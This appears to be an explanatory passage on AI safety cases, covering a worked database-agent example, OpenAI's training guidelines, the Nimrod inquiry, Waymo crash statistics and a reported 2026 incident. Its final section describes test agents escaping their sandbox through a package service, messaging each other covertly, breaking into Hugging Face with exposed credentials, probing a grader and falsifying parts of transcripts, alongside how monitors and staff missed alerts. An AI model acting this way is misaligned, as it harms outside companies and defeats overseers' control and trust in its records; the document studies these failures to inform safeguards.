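A safety case starts with a top claim, such as "this agent will destroy customer data less than once in 50 years". Engineers list the conditions under which the claim holds, called its context, such as the model version and its tasks. They break the top claim into sub-claims that people can check, each of which needs evidence, such as test results or operating records. They then give an argument for why the evidence supports each sub-claim and why the sub-claims together support the top claim. They also record doubts that could defeat a claim, called defeaters.

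A safety case can easily leave out the argument that connects its evidence to its claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a draft case in which the claim that an AI system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on evidence. Even if the model failed every test attack, the case would still need an explanation of why that result applies to real attacks. The testers may not have elicited the model's full abilities, or their practice network may have been harder to break into than a real one.

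Whoever writes a safety case also has to decide what counts as part of the system. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that engineers who draw this boundary too tightly overlook risks they are responsible for, while drawing it too widely makes them answer for things they can't control. The database company should include its backups in the system because its claim depends on them.

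### A short case for the database agent

Suppose the company will accept one unrecoverable loss in 50 years. Its top claim is that the agent has a less than 2% chance each year of causing a loss of customer data that staff can't recover. The context is the current model, the current database and the usual workload, which includes about 20 dangerous commands a year. The case covers the agent's own mistakes but not attacks by outsiders. All the evidence below is invented.

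| Sub-claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions: the agent can't change the backups | Its account has no access to them, and the backup store refused every attempt in a test | An administrator grants wider access during an urgent repair |
| Checks: at most 10% of dangerous commands get past the filter, judge and reviewer together | 20 of 300 dangerous test commands got past all three | Real mistakes look more like routine work than the test commands did |
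| Monitoring: staff notice damage within 30 days, while a good backup still exists | A nightly comparison found all 1,000 deletions that staff planted in a copy of the database | The agent damages data in a way that the comparison doesn't look for |
| Backups: staff can restore the data | Staff restored one backup a month for a year without a failure | An expired encryption key makes every backup unreadable |

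The company tested the three checks together, so it doesn't have to assume that they fail independently. If 10% of the 20 dangerous commands issued each year get through, the agent damages data twice a year. The nightly comparison found all 1,000 planted deletions, so by the rule of three it misses at most about 0.3% of such deletions, with 95% confidence.

The evidence for the backups is much too thin. Twelve restores without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%. With two damaging commands a year, the company could then expect an unrecoverable loss almost every other year. To fix this, it could have a program restore each night's backup on a spare machine. After 600 restores without a failure, which takes about 20 months, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.5%. The yearly chance of an unrecoverable loss is then at most

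2 × (0.3% + 0.5%) = 1.6%

This is only slightly below the limit. The calculation uses 95% upper bounds for the checks, the comparison and the restores. Each test had up to a 5% chance of setting its bound too low, so the company can be at least 85% confident that all three bounds hold. That assumes the test conditions resemble real use and that 20 dangerous commands a year is a good estimate.

Monitoring is now the weakest link. The planted mistakes all deleted whole accounts, but the agent can also overwrite data. Suppose a tester changes 12 customers' addresses in the copy, and the nightly comparison doesn't detect the changes because it only looks for missing accounts. If one in ten damaging commands overwrites data and half of those go unnoticed for 30 days, the yearly chance of an unrecoverable loss rises above 11%. This discovery overturns the top claim, even though the agent, the checks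 and the backups work as before.

The case also helps the company choose a remedy. A better judge that halved the number of damaging commands would still leave the risk at almost three times the limit. Comparing every field instead of only counting accounts would be more useful, as would keeping one backup a month for a year so that staff have longer to notice damage. The company has to reopen the case whenever it replaces its model.

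### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI set out a similar idea for much more capable systems in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), published after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI wants developers to write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for doing well on tasks. A model can already act on other computers during such training, so a safety case started only at release would come too late.

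Some of the guidelines described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* are meant to prevent bad behaviour. Under these, developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating and set blocking thresholds for models that recognise when they are being tested. Automatic graders shouldn't see the model's written reasoning, or the model could learn to hide its intentions from the people and programs that monitor it. Other guidelines are meant to deal with bad behaviour that still gets through. Developers should attack their own sandboxes with versions of the model in training, keep records that no one can alter, and have a live monitor that can alert staff and pause the run.

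IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that OpenAI also wants several senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, to review each safety case, and wants any of them to be able to veto the training run. The leaders in charge of training would answer for the case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges an urgent safety alert in time, the run should pause automatically. Pausing is the right default for the same reason that the database agent's command shouldn't run while a reviewer is away.

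OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Each new level of capability brings complex behaviour that earlier models didn't have. A developer can't test a model it hasn't trained yet, whereas the database company can restore 600 backups and count the failures.

thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement but wouldn't add up to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would also count an attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. That would give developers more evidence, because blocked attempts should be far more common than successful ones. Even a complete list of safeguards is only raw material for a safety case, which also needs a limit and an argument that the safeguards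 keep the risk below it.

By November, OpenAI was describing safety cases as part of its normal work. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before its release. The company keeps frontier training off the live internet and has teams of its strongest models try to escape. Their failures to escape are useful evidence, but only about models of similar strength and willingness to try.

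### What AI safety cases have left out

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York, where researchers have studied safety cases for decades, object that AI researchers cite other industries to justify safety cases but leave out much of what those industries do. If AI developers use the term "safety case" without adopting those industries' methods, we can't use the nuclear industry's record to judge whether their safety cases will work.

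The most important omission from many proposed safety cases for AI is how the model was developed. The developer would argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing dangerous. Aircraft makers argue mainly that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, though they also run tests, such as checking what happens when a bird hits a propeller. In a comparable case for an AI model, the developer might explain how it chose training data to limit what the model could learn about biological weapons, or why it decided to build a model whose reasoning is harder to follow.

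By that standard, OpenAI's September guidelines improved on earlier proposals by starting during training. But they covered only reinforcement learning, not the model's later use inside or outside the company. Feakins and colleagues warn against splitting a safety case by stage, because a decision at one stage can create a hazard at another. The reviews OpenAI described in November cover more stages of a model's life.

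AI safety cases also tend to cover only catastrophes, which one influential proposal defines as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only once it can do that much harm. In other industries, engineers record each hazard from the start in a hazard log, along with who has to deal with it. The database company should likewise log an incident in which the agent wrongly deletes 12 accounts, because the same fault could later cause it to delete 9,000.

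Someone also has to accept the residual risk in writing. Feakins and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned about weapons from its training data. Its developer trains it with human feedback to refuse dangerous requests, then adds further safety training because some requests still succeed. Human feedback can also make a model more likely to flatter its users, so a named person has to decide whether to accept that new risk. Without a written record, outsiders can't tell whether the developer accepted the risk or never noticed it.

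The paper is less convincing on the worst harms. It observes that the severity of an existential catastrophe seems infinite, and suggests that the ALARP principle eases this problem. But if the harm were infinite, no cost of preventing it could be grossly disproportionate, so a developer following ALARP could never stop spending. The top goal in the paper's own example, that a frontier system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", is another zero-error requirement as worded.

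### The Nimrod and the danger of paperwork

In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably leaked and touched a very hot pipe. The manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had finished a safety case for the aircraft the year before.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the safety case should have exposed this danger. But the people preparing the case assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so the work became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems handed over its part of the work with about 40% of the hazards still open and another 30% unclassified. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for a case that only confirms what its authors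 already believe.

Nancy Leveson, who co-ran the experiment with 27 programs, thinks the method itself encourages this. In a 2011 paper, "The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation", she argued that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and discount evidence that it isn't. She wants engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe instead. Her objection fits the Nimrod well, and it also applies to a company that has already announced a release date and asks its own staff to write the safety case.

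One reply is to put counter-arguments into the safety case. The company could reward testers who defeat a sub-claim, as the tester who changed 12 addresses did. OpenAI's guidelines include a "pre-mortem", in which people imagine that a project has failed and explain why. Some AI researchers would go further and have a regulator also read a separate "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues point out that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. That is a reason for caution, but a risk case might still be useful alongside a safety case.

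Another reply is independent review. QinetiQ was the independent adviser for the Nimrod, but Haddon-Cave found that it approved the work without properly checking it. Reviewers therefore need enough time to examine the evidence themselves and a duty to do so.

A safety case also has to change after incidents. In 2004 a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, which should have prompted engineers to reconsider the risk of fire. For the database agent, the company could decide in advance to reopen the case after certain events, such as a failed restore or a damaging command that staff learn of only from a customer's complaint.

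These replies work less well for frontier AI. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under heavy pressure to let development continue, so companies might carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". This is a strong objection to using safety cases as the only check on AI development, but a weaker objection to requiring them, because a reviewer with the power to refuse should do so if a company can't make a convincing case.

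That depends on whether people in the company take a refusal seriously. According to thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned, wants people to look beyond rules and laws to companies' safety culture. The case of the Nimrod aircraft supports his view, since its makers followed much of their procedure without expecting to find anything.

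### Who can check the evidence

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review decisions about a model, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. On 16 November 2026 the company also signed agreements with four outside organisations. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describe the terms:

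| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models might secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; OpenAI can withhold some information and selects the staff that assessors may speak to |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only this run, which is narrower than METR had proposed |
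| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, with access to safety case documents | Six weeks; no publication of results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | The results are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The assessors have less than the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, told NPR that none of them can read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that conversations with employees help assessors find their blind spots. OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for such assessments and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety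 agreement with four firms* reports that the company considers the programme part of its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement.

The assessors can still find important problems. In a pilot that summer, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system for three weeks, with access to internal code, documents and some staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working safeguards, but the researchers haven't verified the fixes. A safety case should treat an unverified fix as a claim that still needs evidence.

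The public got only a broad summary of the pilot's 61-page report, and the researchers couldn't independently reveal what OpenAI had removed. Apollo has better terms, which let it explain how redactions affect its conclusions and prevent OpenAI from demanding a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Anthropic plans to "work towards" comprehensive public review of its risk reports by outsiders, which thezvi considers a soft commitment in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

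The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that even with this access, regulators may overlook value judgements that companies present as technical methods. For example, when GPT-6 Astra refused a dangerous request in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, on the assumption that the model could have done the task. This choice is cautious because it risks overstating the danger rather than missing it, but another developer could choose differently and report a much lower score. Martino Lena wants regulators to list where companies make such choices and require an explanation for each one.

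Britain's AI Security Institute has a more limited role. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it offers to help developers agree on good practice but says it isn't seeking to impose requirements.

OpenAI has since proposed that developers prove their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to cross a capability limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company would base these limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI has published its models' scores, but it calculated them with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Unless an independent assessor can repeat the measurement, a developer could decide for itself when it has to produce a safety case.

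## The driving record of self-driving cars

Governments already allow self-driving cars on public roads, although they know the cars will sometimes hurt people. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Police there have long recorded how often human drivers crash, so researchers can compare Waymo's crash rate with theirs. Nobody can yet make such a comparison for a frontier model or for the company's database agent.

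### Average drivers, careful drivers and the best technology

The German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) concluded that the state may license automated cars only if they can be expected to cause less harm than human driving in general, which it called "a positive balance of risks". If the balance is positive, unavoidable residual risks are no reason to keep the cars off the road. The commission also wanted the technology to prevent accidents wherever "practically possible", so manufacturers must keep improving the cars even after they become safer than human drivers.

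Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim to make self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and to make the roads safer overall. This is a stricter standard than the average human driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A regulator could go further and compare each new self-driving car with the safest one already in service.

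Suppose two companies apply for a licence. Car A is involved in 3 injury crashes per million miles and car B in 1.5. The first and last limits below are Waymo's figures for average human drivers and for its own cars, while the middle one assumes that careful drivers crash 40% less than average:

| Standard | Limit per million miles | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average driver | 3.77 | Passes | Passes |
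| Careful driver | 2.26 | Fails | Passes |
| Best available technology | 0.67 | Fails | Fails |

The middle limit has to be a guess because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) explains that Waymo wanted a benchmark based on a safe driver, since beating drivers at their worst would prove little. Waymo now compares its software with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the road, but it can't derive a crash rate from that model.

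The strictest standard could lead to more crashes than a looser one. If it kept car B off the road and Waymo couldn't expand fast enough to replace it, some of car B's passengers would travel with human drivers, who crash more than twice as often.

### The draft British principles

The British government published its draft principles in June 2026 in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). The document proposes the minimum standard that the Act allows, which is equivalence to careful and competent drivers. The department argues that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that requiring one would delay the cars and their benefits. A planned United Nations regulation, which could take effect in early 2027, uses the same comparison. The department also considers it "unrealistic" to expect no collisions.

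The ten principles describe behaviour, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and responding safely to emergency services, and set no numerical limit. The department considered requiring self-driving cars to have a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but British trials are too small to test such a target, and crash figures become available only after ministers have decided whether to authorise a car. These are good reasons not to rely on a number at first, but they will be weaker when thousands of cars are in service and ministers have to report on the cars' safety every year.

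Two of the principles would restrict how companies use their crash records. Under the first, companies should compare their cars with unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding human drivers, so beating the average driver wouldn't be enough. Under the second, the cars should not disproportionately increase the risk to any group. A company therefore couldn't offset more injuries to cyclists with fewer injuries to passengers.

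The principles are not yet in force. The consultation on them closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The trade association techUK, which supports the proposed standard, wrote in October in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* that the department would now analyse the responses and that Parliament must approve the final version. LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban* reports that Waymo is already testing cars in London and plans to open its service there next year.

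### Waymo's crashes over 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance:

| Outcome | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
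|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |

The counts in the first three rows follow from Waymo's published rates. The intervals come from a standard formula for rare events. They reflect only chance variation in the counts and treat the benchmark as exact.

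The reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. It also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. These make up almost half of Waymo's total. The company doesn't publish who was at fault, so readers can't tell from its figures how often another driver hit a Waymo from behind.

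The latest peer-reviewed paper that Waymo lists covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025 and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. Outside reviewers have therefore examined the method, but not the results for the most recent four-fifths of Waymo's miles.

A positive balance of risks also depends on which trips Waymo's taxis replace. Their injury-crash rate is about 18% of the human benchmark. If fewer than 18% of their miles replace ordinary human driving, and the rest replace safe train journeys or are extra trips, the taxis add more injury crashes than they prevent. That seems unlikely for a taxi service, but crash rates alone can't rule it out.

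### Whether the comparison is fair

People crash more often on some roads than on others. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. To calculate these figures, the company uses data from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most.

Suppose human drivers have six crashes per million miles in a city's centre and one in its suburbs, and drive equally in both. Their average is 3.5. A taxi fleet that does 90% of its driving in the centre needs a benchmark of 5.5 instead:

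0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5

A fleet with 4.5 crashes per million miles would look worse than human drivers without this adjustment and better with it. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day in the same way, because the available figures for human mileage are yearly averages. People crash more at night, so the human benchmark is too high if Waymo does a smaller share of its driving at night than people do.

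Human drivers also don't report every crash, whereas Waymo must report even minor ones. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Waymo raises its benchmark for human crash rates to correct for this. Without the correction, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The company makes no correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are.

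Waymo chose the outcomes and the benchmark and did the peer-reviewed research itself. It publishes the data behind its results, so others can repeat the calculation, but they have to trust the mileage it reports. Even so, the benchmark for injury crashes would have to be more than five times too high to explain the whole difference between it and Waymo's rate, and none of the known problems is nearly large enough to cause that error.

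Less evidence comes from outside the companies. Chen and Shladover's *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used companies' reports to regulators to compare crash rates in San Francisco. Waymo crashed less often than the human benchmark over about a million miles. Its rival Cruise crashed much more often over about 750,000 miles, so one company's good record does not show that another's cars are safe.

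*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares which types of crash are most common among driverless and human-driven cars, so it doesn't need mileage data. Its results are broadly consistent with Waymo's, but this method can't show whether driverless cars crash less often overall. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than even newer human-driven cars, so the age of human-driven cars doesn't explain its advantage.

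### Why deaths are still too few

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically reliable result. At the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Even a record of one death or none would be weak evidence that Waymo is safer, because if it were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, there would be a 20% chance of at most one death and a 5% chance of none.

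The large fall in serious injuries makes it likely that deaths have fallen too, but not necessarily by the same proportion. A car that prevents many crashes at intersections could still have a rare fault that kills people. New software adds uncertainty because Waymo's totals combine many versions.

### The layers around a driverless car

One layer limits where the car may drive. Waymo's cars use only urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, according to Quartz (2026), and its five main cities get little snow. The company can also shrink the area or suspend the service when it finds a problem.

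Another layer is a mix of sensors. Cameras recognise colours and signs, while radar and lidar (which uses laser light) measure distances. If glare keeps a camera from seeing an obstacle, the other sensors can still detect it. But all the sensors feed the same driving software, so they can't help if the software detects an obstacle and reacts wrongly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes such a fault in Waymo's cars, which could detect a flooded lane on faster roads and slow down without stopping.

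When a car's software is uncertain how to proceed, it can request information from a remote assistant, who doesn't steer. If the car can't safely continue, it should enter a minimal risk condition, a stable stop in the least dangerous place. The German commission called this a "safe condition" and required cars to reach it in an emergency without human help.

Stopping one car is usually safe, but a single cause can stop many at once. Waymo's cars shut down during a power cut in San Francisco, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. A hundred stopped cars could block an ambulance even if each had stopped in a sensible place.

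### The Cruise car that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard but hit her too, and she ended up underneath it. Its software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. The taxi was supposed to clear the lane after a side collision, so it tried to pull over and dragged the woman about six metres at up to seven miles per hour.

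Pulling over is often the right fallback, because another vehicle may hit a car stopped in traffic. Here it made the injuries worse. The fallback relied on the same software that had just misjudged the collision, so the same error made the fallback fail too. A safer rule would be to stay still after any impact until the car or a person confirms that nobody is underneath.

Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision. Its recall report to NHTSA estimated that without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven only about five million miles without a driver, so they could easily have had this fault and still had a clean record. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi business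 in December 2024.

### School buses and a good average

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into a Waymo car that had driven around one. NHTSA's *Investigation PE25013* (2025) lists media reports, not crash data, as the reason. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* reports that cameras on buses in Austin recorded at least 22 illegal passes by Waymo cars that school year, and that children were visible in seven of the videos.

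Waymo recalled its software in December 2025. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus could drive on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The National Transportation Safety Board records that the recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo's chief safety officer said when announcing the recall that the company had 12 times fewer crashes with injured pedestrians than human drivers.

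Both facts can be true, because an illegal pass that hits nobody adds nothing to a crash rate. If the fleet illegally passed 100 buses a year and one pass in 500 hit a child, it would hit one child every five years, too few to noticeably change Waymo's crash rate. But a fault in Waymo's software can affect every car that runs it, while a human driver who ignores the rule endangers the children on one route.

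Remote assistance didn't reliably prevent the error either. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) gives this account from the NTSB's preliminary findings. The car had no safeguard against a wrong answer from the assistant.

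Five other vehicles passed the same bus. Waymo told CBS News that its cars do better than people around school buses (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). The Austin school district had counted over 10,000 violations by human drivers a year. To test Waymo's claim, researchers would need to know how often its cars and human drivers each encountered a stopped school bus. Even a lower violation rate than that of human drivers wouldn't excuse a known fault that Waymo could practicably fix.

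The fix may not have worked. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the recall because most of the incidents happened after the update, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. A regulator could address such errors with a separate limit on illegal passes per 1,000 encounters with stopped buses.

A similar problem has occurred on freeways. Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June 2026 after some had entered closed construction zones. On 5 November three more entered such zones in California, and the next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. The state banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, although Waymo said that the construction zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. The company then suspended freeway rides everywhere, as Kelety (2026) reports in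 *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. Waymo's comparison of its cars with human drivers couldn't have revealed this danger because it leaves out freeways. California acted on near misses rather than waiting for a car to hit a construction worker.

### Which other AI systems the method suits

Crash statistics are useful because injury crashes are frequent enough to count, companies have to report them, and each one usually harms only a few people. Other AI systems whose failures share these features could be tested in a similar way. Suppose a company's AI agent runs 200,000 database commands a year, and human administrators make a harmful mistake in one of every 2,000. The administrators would make about 100 such mistakes in the same number of commands. If the agent made only 50, the company would have good evidence after one year that the agent was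 safer than its staff at this work. Few companies keep such records of human mistakes, so many would have to start collecting them before they introduced an agent.

The method can't show that the agent will destroy customer data less than once in 50 years, because the company would have to wait far too long. It also works poorly for harms that people cause on purpose. Few people try to make taxis crash, so last year's crash rate is a reasonable guide to next year's, but criminals who use a model can change their methods as soon as one of them finds a weakness.

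Harms that spread are even harder to manage. Waymo could start with a small fleet and use each year's record to decide whether to expand. Even a terrible crash in that fleet would probably have killed only a few people. Waymo could also suspend the service after a crash, and the injuries would not spread. But if a model helps someone release a contagious virus, switching off the model won't stop the infections.

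## Incidents of 2026 in which several safeguards failed

Nobody keeps statistics like Waymo's for AI agents. The public has only a few incident reports, mostly from the companies whose agents did the damage. These reports can't show how often safeguards fail, but some are detailed enough for readers to trace how several safeguards failed in one incident.

The best-documented case is from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives the company's account. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, examined how the agents behaved in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

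### The layers around OpenAI's test

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and use security flaws. Each agent worked in its own sandbox without direct access to the internet. An internal service fetched the software packages the agents needed. This service was partly a safety measure, because the agents didn't have to contact outside sites themselves.

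| Layer | What happened |
|---|---|
| Safeguards against dangerous cyber activity | OpenAI had switched them off or reduced them, so that the test would measure the models' full abilities |
| Separation between agents | Agents left messages for each other in the shared package service |
| Separation from the internet | The network blocked direct connections, but agents got out through flaws in the package service |
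| Monitoring of network activity | It raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July, and then on 19 July, after the break-in |
| Monitoring of agents' written reasoning | It mainly covered models that employees used for coding, not research runs like this one |
| Human response | Staff let the run continue after the first alert |

Switching off the first layer was reasonable, since a test can't measure what a model can do if the model refuses to do it. But this left only containment and monitoring as safeguards during a test of the skills an agent would need to escape.

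The test also gave agents a reason to cheat, because no model had ever solved 198 of its tasks and some of these may be impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. OpenAI had trained the main model involved, an internal research model, to be very persistent. During training, it had sometimes earned rewards by probing systems it wasn't supposed to touch, and it did this more often as training went on.

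### Two months of warnings

The first message appeared on 12 May, when an agent in a training run couldn't get a file and left a note asking other agents for it. By 26 May, agents had used the package service to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access around the same time, more than six weeks before the break-in.

On 26 June agents gained administrator rights over the package service, and a monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The responders correctly traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were exchanging messages through the service. But the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

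The agents' activity went on for another week, until it overloaded the service. OpenAI then discovered that agents had taken over the service. The company rebuilt it, blocked the known flaws and stopped giving new runs a shared password. The leaders responsible for incident response still hadn't realized that the agents were working together. Tests resumed on 7 July, and within about a day agents had reached the internet again through a previously unknown flaw.

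### The break-in and its discovery

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the internet and used them along with flaws in the company's systems. On 11 July they began running commands on its servers, and in less than 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several clusters of machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

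OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. Agents had found a way to generate correct answers within hours, but they expected the program to check how they had obtained those answers. The hundreds of agents that attacked another company may therefore have done so partly to get past a check that, as far as the researchers know, OpenAI had never built.

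Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July OpenAI received an alert about a separate attack by agents on its own infrastructure. While investigating, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI learned that it was responsible for the Hugging Face attack when it asked Hugging Face to cancel these credentials and heard that they had already been cancelled.

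OpenAI's alert came eight days after its agents first got into Hugging Face's servers. If other agents hadn't also attacked OpenAI's own systems, the company might have taken longer to find out.

Some safeguards at Hugging Face did limit the damage. Its permissions blocked some of the agents' requests, its staff replaced stolen credentials, and a code change the agents proposed never reached the live system. The agents' aims may have mattered as much. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Many agents' runs also stopped early on 12 July, and the outside researchers don't know why. Companies can't rely on similar aims or early stops to limit the damage in future incidents.

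### Would the missing layers have worked?

OpenAI says its current monitor of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. In preliminary tests, the instructions and software the company uses for released products made agents over 100 times less likely to compromise systems during ExploitGym. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones.

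These claims are plausible, but OpenAI revised its monitor after the incident, so it is judging the new version on a case its developers already knew. An earlier alert also might not have helped, since staff received one two weeks before the break-in and let the run continue. A new rule on how staff respond may therefore matter more than the better monitor. Under this rule, staff are expected to pause the activity after a severe alert unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The alarm on 27 June was real, so the rule should have stopped the run.

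The plan also requires two separate layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one around the wider cluster. They will fail together less often only if the same flaw can't compromise both.

The two reports differ on whether agents falsified records of their actions. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts to make it look as if the agent had run a different command. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors receive. Both can be true if OpenAI keeps a separate record that agents can't alter. A safety case that relied on monitoring would have to show that OpenAI keeps such a record.

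The outside researchers couldn't settle everything in their six days at OpenAI, and the company's response to the incident and its planned remedies were outside their scope. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but they say they noted any important removals. They acknowledge considering whether harsh treatment might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, but they stand by their conclusions.

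### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

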